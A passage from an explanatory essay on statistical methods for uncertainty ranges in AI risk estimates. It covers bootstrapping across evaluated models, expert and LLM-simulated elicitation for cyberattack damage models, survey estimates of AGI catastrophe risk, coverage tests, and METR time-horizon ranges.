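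In the strategy game, more capable models made better forecasts over the shortest period (rank correlation 0.67) but worse ones over the longest (−0.42). Merrill and colleagues attribute the worse long-period forecasts to the upper percentiles, which more capable models raised in line with past growth and which were therefore far too high when the growth stopped.

To estimate the range around each correlation, Merrill and colleagues drew 10,000 bootstrap samples of the models, with replacement, and kept the forecasting questions fixed. They kept each model's capability and accuracy paired, since redrawing the two separately would have destroyed the correlation and centred the results on zero. With 28 models, the correlation of −0.42 had a 95% range of −0.72 to −0.02. They caution that the bootstrap "does not increase the cross-model N", the number of models compared. They use it to check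 whether the result is stable across different selections of the models they evaluated.

They also point out that their set contains near-duplicates. Two of Mistral's three entries were the same model under different names, two of xAI's differed only in a setting, and three of OpenAI's were different sizes of one release. The 28 models came from 16 release lineages. If each lineage counted as one independent draw and the correlation stayed at −0.42, a standard approximation would give a 95% range of about −0.76 to 0.10, which includes zero.

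The correlation became stronger when they kept one model per lineage. It was −0.68 with the most capable model from each lineage and −0.55 with the least capable. They also drew 10,000 random sets of one model per lineage. Every set gave a negative correlation, and the middle 90% of the correlations lay between −0.76 and −0.46. This interval reflects only the choice of model within each lineage. It does not cover the uncertainty from having only 16 lineages, because every set includes all 16.

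The measles result is more fragile. The correlation for forecasts 16 weeks ahead was −0.40, but it fell to −0.20 without the three Mistral models, which are closely related and were among the best forecasters on this task. Merrill and colleagues attribute the loss of statistical significance to the smaller number of models, but the correlation itself also halved. When they kept only the most capable model from each lineage, the correlation was −0.53. It was −0.32 with only the least capable, which was not statistically significant.

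### Which models get evaluated

Resampling models or lineages shows how much results vary within the kind of sample the analyst has. It cannot correct for how the models were selected, and evaluated models are not a random selection. According to *The Price of Intelligence*, companies and leaderboards test leading models on more benchmarks than other models. The typical standard error of its capability estimates falls from 0.187 in the least capable fifth of models to 0.084 in the most capable fifth. Trend studies may narrow the selection further. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) notes that METR tested 28 models but treated only 15 of them as state of the art, and it uses the same 15. Those models are suitable for studying the frontier, but they would give a poor estimate of the typical risk from all models in use.

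Models can also drop out because they fail the test. Merrill and colleagues excluded three models because too many of their answers lacked a usable forecast. They later tried three smaller models, two of which failed to reach the required 80% of usable answers on any set of questions they attempted. Several older models were no longer available from the hosting services used in the study. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that their result therefore applies to models above a minimum level of competence. In a risk estimate, similar exclusions would remove models with a low C and raise the typical value of R.

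Selecting which models to evaluate can even create a correlation. Suppose that log C and log D are independent and normally distributed across all models, with equal variance, and that evaluators test only the 20% of models with the highest C × D. A model with few users then gets tested only if it is very capable, so log C and log D have a correlation of about −0.64 among the tested models. Joint resampling would carry this correlation into the range for R, although it does not exist among models in general.

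An analyst who knows how evaluators chose the models can correct for uneven selection by giving more weight to the kinds of model that evaluators rarely test. If evaluators never test some kind of model, such as systems that developers use only internally, no weighting can represent it, and the analyst has to estimate its factors another way.

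## Ranges built from expert judgement

Analysts ask experts to estimate factors that cannot be measured, such as how many criminal groups will use next year's AI models and how much damage each of their attacks will do. The answers form the same kind of table as the estimates for evaluated models, with a value from each expert for every factor. An expert who gives a high value for one factor may also give high values for the others.

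### Nine cyberattack models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied SaferAI's method to nine kinds of attack. These range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and include ransomware against small and large companies. Each model estimates economic damage:

expected annual damage = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

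The first two factors multiply to give the number of attempts, like D in the three-factor example, and the third is the success rate, like C × E. The success rate is itself a product, because an attack has several steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and all of them must succeed. Experts estimate the probability that each step succeeds, given that the previous one did.

The team first used incident data and threat reports to estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether these reviews catch errors, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model and gave it to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

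Murray and colleagues then estimated how the factors change with an AI's scores on Cybench and BountyBench. Each factor depends on one of the two benchmarks, and the attackers' AI is rated by the hardest task it can solve. They report results for two levels of ability. "State of the art" means the best scores of October 2025, 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, and "saturated" means an AI that solves every task. GPT-5.5 scores 94% on Cybench, so leading models are now closer to the saturated level on that benchmark.

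### From an expert's answer to a distribution

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine models, ransomware against small companies. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to make 50 estimates, each consisting of four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts chose their own confidence levels because earlier research suggests that this reduces overconfidence.

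The experts first answered alone and wrote down their reasons. They then discussed one another's answers in an online workshop led by people with strong forecasting records, and answered alone again. The simulation used only the second answers. To save time, the team did not ask about steps that had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

A computer then fits a distribution to each answer. Suppose an expert gives a step a 30% chance of success, with bounds of 15% and 55% and 80% confidence. The fitted Beta distribution peaks near 30% and puts about 80% of its probability between the bounds. For counts and dollar amounts, which have no natural upper limit, the team uses a PERT distribution. This is a Beta curve stretched between a lowest value a and a highest value b, with its peak at m and a mean of

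(a + 4m + b) / 6

The best guess becomes the peak because experts tend to report the value they find most likely. The mean can be much higher than the peak. If a is 20, m is 50 and b is 400, the mean is about 103, roughly twice the best guess. Multiplying the experts' best guesses would therefore not give the expected damage.

### Why each draw uses one expert

For each run of the Monte Carlo simulation, Murray and colleagues pick one expert at random and draw every factor from that expert's distributions to preserve the correlation between an expert's answers.

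In the three-factor example, suppose one hypothetical expert gives medians of 0.02 for C, 6 for E and 20,000 for D, which multiply to 2,400 successes a year. A second gives 0.005, 1.5 and 5,000, which multiply to about 38. Both give every factor a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.15 log10 units, a factor of 1.4. The table compares drawing all three factors from one expert with drawing each factor from either expert at random, which loses the correlation between them.

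| | One expert per draw | Experts mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Median of R | 300 | 300 |
| Mean of R | 1,460 | 700 |
| 90% range | 17 to 5,200 | 32 to 2,900 |
| Chance of more than 3,000 successes | 18% | 5% |
| Chance of 100 to 900 successes | 5% | 57% |

Mixing halves the mean and narrows the range. It also puts most of the probability between 100 and 900 successes, although each expert gives that range only a 5% chance. In three-quarters of the mixed draws, one expert's high answers partly cancel the other's low answers, producing an opinion that neither expert holds.

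Mixing can also make a range too wide. Suppose one expert counts every query as an attempt and expects 10,000 attempts with a 1% success rate. Another counts each session of ten queries as an attempt and expects 1,000 attempts with a success rate of about 10%. Both expect about 100 successes, but half of the mixed draws would combine one expert's number of attempts with the other's success rate, giving either 10 or 1,000 successes.

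Drawing one expert at a time gives outliers a lot of influence. With nine experts, each supplies a ninth of the draws, so an expert far above the others determines the highest 11% of the results, including the upper end of the 90% range. A larger panel would reduce any one person's influence but would not steadily narrow the range, because the method keeps the disagreement between experts instead of averaging their estimates.

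### A survey that mixed its respondents

Froolow's essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 contest entry, shows how much this choice can matter with real survey answers. Froolow estimated the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), once invented, escapes human control and causes an existential catastrophe. He adapted a chain of six conditional probabilities from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. One is the probability that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use. Froolow asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the six probabilities, and 14 of them considered themselves at least marginally expert.

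The simulation created 5,000 synthetic estimates. For each one, it drew an answer to each of the six questions separately, usually from six different people, and multiplied the answers. The results had a mean of about 9.6%, and about half were below 3%. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the average back to a probability.

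Separate draws produce many low results because one low answer makes the whole product low. If a tenth of the answers to each question are below 5%, then 47% of the synthetic estimates contain at least one such answer and are therefore below 5%. If the same tenth of respondents gave all the low answers, keeping each person's answers together would reduce that share to 10%.

Respondents who are pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about the others. When Froolow multiplied each person's own six answers, the mean rose from 9.6% to about 17.3%. The geometric mean of the odds rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%. It changes little because the average logarithm of a product is the same however one pairs the answers, and odds are close to probabilities when both are small. (Some respondents skipped questions, so the two calculations do not use exactly the same data.)

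The choice of average therefore matters even more than the correlation. If one respondent gives every step a 20% chance and another gives every step 95%, their products are 0.006% and 74%, with a mean of 37%. Mixing their answers across steps lowers the mean to 3.6%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds of their own products instead gives 1.3%.

The ordinary mean is the right average for estimating how likely the catastrophe is. If there is an even chance that the risk is 1% and an even chance that it is 35%, the probability of catastrophe is 18%. The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable choice for combining several people's forecasts of the same event, since it has performed well in some tests. But most of the 5,000 synthetic estimates combine answers in ways that no respondent did, so they aren't forecasts that anyone made.

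A distribution over a probability is called a second-order distribution. For a bet on a single event, only its mean matters, but its spread shows how much the estimate could change with further research. Froolow's better argument is that a world with a 1% risk and a world with a 35% risk call for different policies, so it is valuable to find out which one we live in, and a single figure of 18% would hide the difference.

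Froolow acknowledges that the method is very sensitive to correlated answers, but considers the conclusion robust. The correlations in the survey were mostly modest, and merging the six steps into four still left many very low results. The headline figure is less robust because it depends heavily on a few extreme answers. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raised it to about 7%.

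### How much the cyber experts disagreed

In the ransomware study, the experts disagreed much more about counts and dollar amounts than about probabilities. Disagreement about counts and dollar amounts, which have no upper limit, also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly constant. Murray and colleagues note that this may partly be because probabilities can't exceed 1. If one expert gives a step a 50% chance of success, another can differ by a factor of ten or more only by giving it 5% or less.

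An expert who knows less than the others should give wider bounds. To test this, the team calculated each expert's rank correlation between the width of their bounds and the distance of their best guess from the group's mean. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts had a strong tendency to give wider bounds when they were far from the group, while others hardly did. This is weak evidence about accuracy, since the whole group may be wrong. Large quantities also tend to produce both wide bounds and large distances, which could raise the correlation even if an expert couldn't tell when they knew less.

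Some individual answers also had problems. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline for a world without AI, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same value for a factor at every level of AI ability.

For nearly all nine models, the distribution of total damage widened from the baseline to the state of the art, and again to saturation. In the human estimates for ransomware, the mean was higher than the 75th percentile. In a lognormal distribution, this happens only when the standard deviation exceeds 0.59 log10 units, so a 90% range would extend at least a factor of 9 above and below the median.

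The team measured each factor's contribution to this uncertainty by how far the distribution of total damage shifts when one learns the factor's value. The four main factors contributed similar amounts, so much of the range would remain even with better data on one of them. In the three-factor example, by contrast, D alone supplied more than half of the variance.

The main driver of the increase in risk differed from model to model, but it was never the number of attempts per actor. Because the factors multiply, the team divided the increase between them on a logarithmic scale, where a factor that quadruples counts for twice as much as one that doubles.

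State-of-the-art AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models, most of all for phishing by amateurs. It lowered the expected damage for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. One reason is that the language models that simulated the experts predicted that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. The other is that their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. In the PERT example, lowering b from 400 to 100 reduces the mean from 103 to 53 without changing the best guess. If the means for the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the damage per attack all fell by the same proportion, expected damage would fall to about a seventh. Part of the apparent reduction in damage may therefore come from how the estimators stated their uncertainty.

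### The independence that remains

Drawing one expert at a time preserves the differences between experts, but the computer still draws that expert's factors independently. An expert who overestimates how well contest puzzles predict real attacks may give estimates that are too high for every step. For each of the two invented experts, the 90% range for R extends a factor of 2.7 to either side of the median. It would extend a factor of 4.0 if the errors in each pair of factors had a correlation of 0.5.

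The models also leave out how attackers respond to success, although this response links the probability of success to the number of actors. They treat alternative techniques as independent, which overstates the risk if the techniques tend to fail against the same well-defended targets.

In their paper on the method, Murray and colleagues recommend representing a known shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, as a variable that influences several factors. They mention copulas for cases where the cause is unknown, but left them out of the cyber models for simplicity. A copula for ten factors would also need 45 correlations, on top of the 50 estimates the experts already had to make. Badly estimated correlations could make the result worse, but leaving them out has the same effect as setting them all to zero.

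The benchmark scores are already a shared cause of this kind. The team fixed the scores for the published results, so uncertainty about them did not widen the range. An analyst who is unsure how capable the next AI model will be could instead enter a distribution of scores, and all the factors that depend on a benchmark would then tend to rise and fall together.

### Many narrow questions or one direct question

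An analyst could avoid combining factors by asking each expert for a range for the total damage. The expert would then have to consider the correlations, and could also consider things the formula leaves out, such as feedback from attackers and defenders, government intervention and a shortage of easy targets. Any of these could change the total more than a better estimate of one factor would.

Asking experts narrow questions about each factor can also hide disagreement. Suppose the experts agree on every factor but differ tenfold on the total. They must then disagree about how the factors combine or about something missing from the formula. A simulation based on their answers about the factors would give a small range that leaves out this disagreement, because the analyst chose the formula without asking the experts about it.

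Narrow questions are easier to answer, and experts are more likely to interpret them the same way. Two experts who disagree about total damage may simply have different attacks in mind. Unlike a single total, separate estimates of each factor also show which assumption causes a disagreement. Elicitation studies from the 1980s and 1990s generally favoured breaking questions into parts, although they did not concern AI.

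Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the more finely an analyst divides an attack into steps, the more routes the model misses that an expert would have considered when answering a broader question. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for each small step, and the product of their estimates may then not describe any coherent attack.

Froolow's survey included a direct question about the probability of catastrophe and separate questions about each of six steps leading to it. The typical direct answer was 23.2%, while the product of the typical answers to the six steps was 18.7%. Among self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The direct answers may be higher because respondents had in mind routes to catastrophe that the six steps exclude, or respondents may have been inconsistent. The true risk is unknown, so the comparison cannot show which method is more accurate.

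Experts could be asked to estimate the overall risk directly as well as its factors, which would add only one estimate for each level of AI ability. The direct estimate would be a check on the one calculated from the factors. If an expert's direct range is much wider than the range calculated from the same expert's factors, the calculation probably omits a correlation or a source of uncertainty. If the central values differ, the formula may lack a factor.

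### Language models as simulated experts

Because human experts were scarce, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate values for the other eight cyberattack models. It produced estimates in the roles of five invented specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the estimates for implausible values. The team also used it to estimate values for the ransomware model, to compare its estimates with those of the nine human experts.

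The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their counts and dollar amounts were up to 70% lower. If the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the damage were all 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. The human experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger, though both groups may be wrong.

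The simulated experts also agreed more with one another than the human experts did. The human experts' range for total damage became steadily more heavy-tailed at higher levels of AI ability, but the simulated experts' range did not. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI.

A panel can give good central estimates but poor ranges. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. Each panel had to estimate an AI agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark from the results of other agents. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98, with an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. But the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

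They also repeated the ransomware study with both models. The panels' probabilities were again close to those of the human experts, but their counts differed, and not always in the same direction. At high levels of AI ability, Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates of the number of attackers and attempts than the human experts did, while GPT-5.1's estimates were closer to theirs. Simulated experts therefore don't always give low counts, so an analyst cannot correct their counts with a fixed multiplier.

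One large difference came from the wording of a question. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays a ransom and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The question was meant to cover only victims who pay, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median at every level. The misread starting value was 70% too low, so a similar ambiguity may explain part of the gap that Murray and colleagues found. The error was also correlated across the panel, so agreement among the five experts did not reveal it.

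Giving one language model several personas does little to protect against such errors. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the personas had seen a summary of one another's answers, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models shrank only to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round answers and from the disagreement between different language models. Drawing one simulated expert per run would keep each persona's answers together, but if all the personas use the same model, the resulting range leaves out most of the disagreement between models.

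## Testing whether a range is honest

Calling a range a "90%" range is a claim about its coverage, whether the range comes from a formula, a set of evaluated models or a panel of experts. Coverage is the share of cases in which ranges made by the same procedure contain the true value. A range is honest if its coverage is at least the stated percentage. One range is not enough to measure coverage, because it either contains the true value or doesn't. A test therefore needs many cases with known true values. Risk analysts have few such cases, so they usually have to invent them.

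### Simulating coverage

To test the whole-model bootstrap on samples of six, an analyst can invent a population of models in which log R follows a bell curve with a mean of 2.5. A computer draws six models from this population, builds a 90% range for the mean from those six alone, and checks whether the range contains 2.5. It does this 10,000 times, drawing six new models each time. If 8,100 of the ranges contain 2.5, the coverage is 81%. With that many repetitions, simulation noise is less than one percentage point.

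The result depends on the invented population, so several are worth trying, including skewed ones and ones with related models. If a procedure fails the test even when all its assumptions hold, its arithmetic is wrong. Even a procedure that passes may still fail on real models if they differ from the invented ones in ways that matter.

The same test shows the effect of neglecting correlation. In the three-factor example, assuming independence gives a 90% range that extends a factor of 7.7 to either side of the median. If the errors in each pair of factors actually have a correlation of 0.5, that range contains the true R in only 77% of cases.

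### Width and the interval score

A 90% range from 39 to 2,300 successes a year is dishonest, despite its width, if ranges produced the same way contain the true value only 77% of the time. The range has to be wide enough for the errors the procedure actually makes. High coverage doesn't guarantee that a range is useful, however. An analyst who always stated a range from a millionth of the median to a million times the median would almost never be wrong, but nobody could base a decision on the result. An analyst could even reach exactly 90% coverage by stating an enormous range nine times out of ten and an absurdly narrow one the tenth time.

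The interval score combines the two requirements. For a 90% range,

score = width + 20 × distance by which the true value lies outside the range

and lower scores are better. The 20 is 2 divided by 0.10, the share of cases that a 90% range may miss. On the log10 scale, the range from 39 to 2,300 has a width of 1.77. It scores 1.77 if the true R is 300. If the true R is 5,000, which is 0.34 units above the upper end, it scores about 8.5. The average score is lowest when the ends of the range are the true 5th and 95th percentiles, so an analyst gains nothing on average by shading the range in either direction.

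The table compares four ranges for the three-factor example when the true correlation between each pair of errors is 0.5.

| Correlation the analyst assumes | Factor either side | Coverage | Width (log10 units) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 | 77% | 1.77 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 16.6 | 90% | 2.44 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 30 | 95% | 2.96 | 3.2 |
| None (fixed range) | 1,000,000 | 100% | 12 | 12 |

Assuming too much correlation does less harm here than assuming too little, partly because the penalty for a miss is steep. This would not hold for every true correlation. If the errors were really independent, the range built on a correlation of 1 would be the worst of the first three.

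### Six independent models, or three pairs

Six models are too few for a bootstrap range to be honest, even if they are independent and log R follows a bell curve. The reason lies in the ratio

t = (sample mean − true mean) / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the sample, calculated with n − 1 as the divisor. When the six models happen to be similar, s is too small and the range too short, so an honest 90% range has to reach 2.015 on this scale instead of 1.645, as in the t interval calculated earlier. The limit depends on the number of independent deviations from the mean, called degrees of freedom, which is five for six models.

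The bootstrap range reaches only 1.645 × √(5/6) = 1.50 standard errors, because it also divides the squared deviations by six instead of five. With five degrees of freedom, t lies within 1.50 of zero about 81% of the time. For 30 independent models the same calculation gives 88%, so the problem shrinks as the sample grows.

Now suppose that the six models are three pairs of identical siblings. There are then only three independent values and two degrees of freedom, so an honest 90% range has to extend 2.92 standard errors either side of the sample mean. An analyst who ignores the pairs calculates the standard error as s/√9 when it should be s/√3. The resulting range extends only 0.95 correct standard errors either side, and it covers the true mean about 56% of the time.

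| Six models | Procedure | Reach on the t scale | Reach needed for 90% | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Redraw models | 1.50 | 2.02 | 81% |
| Three identical pairs | Redraw models | 0.95 | 2.92 | 56% |
| Three identical pairs | Redraw pairs | 1.34 | 2.92 | 69% |
| Three identical pairs | t interval on the three pair values | 2.92 | 2.92 | 90% |

These figures treat the bootstrap distribution as a bell curve, which is a rough approximation with so few values. They still show that redrawing whole lineages stops the analyst from counting siblings as separate evidence but doesn't correct for estimating a spread from only three values. The t interval does both, but it is about three times as wide on the logarithmic scale as the range with 56% coverage.

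### Coverage when data are nested

Measurements of a single model's capability have a similar structure, since attempts belong to tasks and tasks belong to families. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this structure a bootstrap has to account for in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They built a benchmark for AI agents that operate a phone screen, made up of 15 mobile apps. Each app has several scenarios, such as sending money to someone, and each scenario has many configurations, which differ in stored data, visual theme and starting screen. The agent attempts each configuration several times.

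D'Oro and colleagues simulated 200 data sets, each with 15 apps, 8 scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and 3 attempts per configuration. They took the apps' success rates from a real evaluation, where the rates ranged from 16% to 62%. The standard deviation was 25 percentage points between scenarios in the same app and 5 points between configurations of the same scenario. They then built nominal 95% ranges for the average success rate from 500 resamples of each data set.

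Redrawing only the attempts gave coverage of 17%. Redrawing configurations as well raised it to 56%, and redrawing scenarios too raised it to 95%. With 200 data sets, the 56% figure could be off by several points, but the differences are far too large to be noise.

Scenarios matter so much because there are few of them and they differ widely. The 120 scenarios alone give the average a standard error of 25/√120, or 2.3 points. Treating all 9,720 attempts as independent would give 0.5 points. Under that assumption, more attempts at the same scenarios would narrow the calculated range further without bringing the average closer to the truth. D'Oro and colleagues never redraw the apps, which they regard as a chosen set rather than a sample. Their 95% range therefore applies only to performance on these 15 apps, and an analyst who used the score as the factor C for other software would need a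 wider range.

A program that sorts texts into categories may do well on one person's writing and badly on another's. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) studied this problem by simulating a population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The program was right 90% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between people. She drew 1,000 samples for each number of people from 5 to 50, with about 3 texts per person in one design and about 30 in the other, and built 95% ranges in several ways.

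With 30 texts per person, a standard formula that treated every text as independent produced 95% ranges that contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time. The formula for factors that share one correlation explains why. With a correlation of about 0.11 between a person's texts, the variance of the average is 1 + 29 × 0.11 = 4.2 times what it would be for independent texts. The ranges should therefore have been about twice as wide, and a 95% range of half the proper width contains the true value about two-thirds of the time.

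For 20 people with 30 texts each, resampling whole people with all their texts raised coverage to 91.7%. Resampling people and then texts within each person raised it to 94.7%, as did an adjusted formula with a t correction. With only 3 texts per person, ordinary resampling of texts gave average coverage of about 92%. Resampling only people came close to 95%, while resampling both people and texts gave ranges that were wider than necessary.

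Redrawing both levels is therefore not always better. The differences between people's observed scores already contain the noise from having few texts, and redrawing the texts adds that noise a second time. In Anglin's simulation, this makes the range about 22% wider with 3 texts per person and 10% wider with 30. With 20 people, the missing t correction would also have widened the range by about 10%, so part of the good result comes from two errors cancelling.

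Both studies also found that ranges often miss the true rate at the bottom level, when a model succeeds or fails almost every time. When Anglin drew 10 independent texts and the true success rate was 95%, the ordinary bootstrap's range included that rate only 38% of the time. In about 60% of such samples, all 10 results are successes, so every resample is identical and the range has no width. D'Oro and colleagues found the same problem with the textbook formula for a proportion, whose range included the true rate 25% of the time with three attempts per configuration.

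Dangerous capabilities often lie near the other extreme, zero. If C is really 0.01 and an evaluator makes 100 attempts, there is a 37% chance that none succeeds. In that case, both ends of the bootstrap range for C are zero, and so are both ends of the range for R = C × E × D, however large E and D are. To avoid this, Anglin adds one invented success and one invented failure to the data before resampling. D'Oro and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a formula that has a similar effect and kept close to 95% coverage even with a single attempt.

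### METR's ranges as a real test

METR's time horizons allow a test on real data, because METR has published ranges and later revised the estimates. The figures here are 50% horizons, the task lengths at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. METR fits a curve to each model's results on about 230 tasks. It then gets a 95% range by resampling task families, then tasks, then attempts, the same procedure that did well in the two simulations.

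METR says its time-horizon ranges have historically extended about a factor of two in each direction, and further for recent models, because few tasks are hard enough to show where those models fail. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of that range depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

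In January 2026, METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228 and published old and new estimates for seven models side by side.

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | Old 95% range | New estimate | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 110 to 1,268 | 320 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 68 to 281 | 214 | Yes |
| o3 | 94 | 48 to 165 | 121 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 44 to 144 | 101 | Yes |
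| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 28 to 94 | 60 | Yes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 4.0 to 16.1 | 3.6 | No |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 2.5 to 10.3 | 3.5 | Yes |

The test is weak, so six out of seven is only limited evidence that the ranges are honest. A 95% range should contain the true value 95% of the time, but this test compares the ranges with new estimates, which have errors of their own. If the old and new estimates had independent errors of equal size, an honest range would contain the new estimate about 83% of the time. The errors here are not independent, because METR kept 155 of the 170 old tasks, some of them in revised form. This should have made agreement more likely. The seven results are not separate tests either, since all the models faced the same change of tasks. Both versions of GPT-4 moved down and all five later models moved up.

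### What METR's resampling leaves out

A fault in the fitting procedure shifts all the resamples together, as weak elicitation of every model does. In March 2026, METR found that a penalty term had made the fitted curves too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Other choices matter more. METR's standard curve assumes that a strong model almost never fails a very short task. Real models sometimes do, which flattens the fitted curve. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Leaving out the public tasks lowered the original horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of this drop came from five research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any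 of the public tasks, so the drop may only show how much a few tasks can affect the estimate, which the bootstrap is meant to represent.

The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and it had to rely on estimated lengths for most of the longest tasks. Correcting for this noise might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by around 30%, but METR cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

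METR concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the horizon inside the published range. This is true when the choices are varied one at a time. Combining the private tasks with the noise correction gives between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, depending on the curve. The lowest of these figures is just below the published range, which starts at 5.3 hours (5 hours 18 minutes). METR warns against relying on the combined figures because the noise correction is very uncertain. But they show that a range can be wide enough to cover each omitted error separately and still be too narrow when several errors shift the estimate in the same direction.

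*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how uncertainty in human completion times affects METR's time horizons. Treating the errors in those times as independent widened the ranges by only 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same number doesn't change their growth rate. Whether errors are shared or separate therefore matters far more for the level of capability than for the trend.

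An analyst can test some of these choices by fitting the curve without certain tasks, predicting the model's results on them, and scoring the predictions. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, did this for 26 models with 12 measures of accuracy. Using one slope for all models beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of the 12. METR had also found that the shared slope predicted held-out task families best. For Opus 4.6, the shared slope gives a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% shorter than the published 12 hours.

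Nguyen and Fithian improved the predictions further by letting difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An analyst who used a constant multiplier to convert horizons into the factor C would introduce an error that METR's ranges do not include.

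The latest models are too capable for the test to measure reliably. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

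### Predictions about harms that have not happened

An analyst can't compare a full risk estimate with a harm that has never occurred, but can check predictions that parts of the estimate imply. The easiest test to arrange is to set aside the newest model, build a range for it from the older ones, and then see whether its estimate falls within that range. The model set aside should be the newest because the aim is to forecast, and it is much easier to predict a model from those released both before and after it.

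In the earlier example with six models, the trend in the first five predicts about 11,000 successes a year for the sixth, with a 90% range of 330 to 380,000. The sixth model's estimate is 16,000, so the range passes, but it is so wide that it would have passed with almost any plausible figure. The interval score includes this width, which is about 3.1 orders of magnitude. The test also compares one estimate with another, so it would not reveal an elicitation error shared by all six models.

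An analyst who already knows a result can adjust the range to fit it, perhaps without noticing. Registering the prediction by publishing the range beforehand prevents this. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Seven weeks later, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, she judged her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. But Opus 4.6's measured range of 5.3 to 66 hours contains her entire range from 15 to 40, so the measurement is too imprecise to settle whether her forecast was right.

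An uplift study, which compares how well participants with and without access to an AI model do a task, could test factors closer to harm. Analysts could register ranges for the observed result before the study begins. These ranges should be wider than ranges for the true success rate, because the observed result also varies by chance. Suppose an analyst's 90% range for the true rate with AI is 20% to 45%, and the study has 20 participants in that group. The range for the observed rate should then be about 11% to 54%. An analyst who registered 20% to 45% would seem overconfident even if that range were honest for the true rate.

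Incident data can test D and the overall product for harms that are common but not catastrophic, such as fraud. Many incidents go unreported, so the reporting rate becomes another factor. In the three-factor example, if the reporting rate is about 10% of successes, with a standard deviation of 0.3 log10 units, the median number of reports is 30 a year and the 90% range is roughly 3 to 310. Counts of 12 and 200 would both fit. A count of zero would be strong evidence that something in the estimate was wrong, but it wouldn't show which factor.

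Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about how likely a rare catastrophe is. The probability of ten such years in a row is 90% if the true chance is 1% a year, and 99.9% if it is 0.01%. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore hardly help to choose between these two estimates, although they differ by a factor of 100.

### What a pass would show

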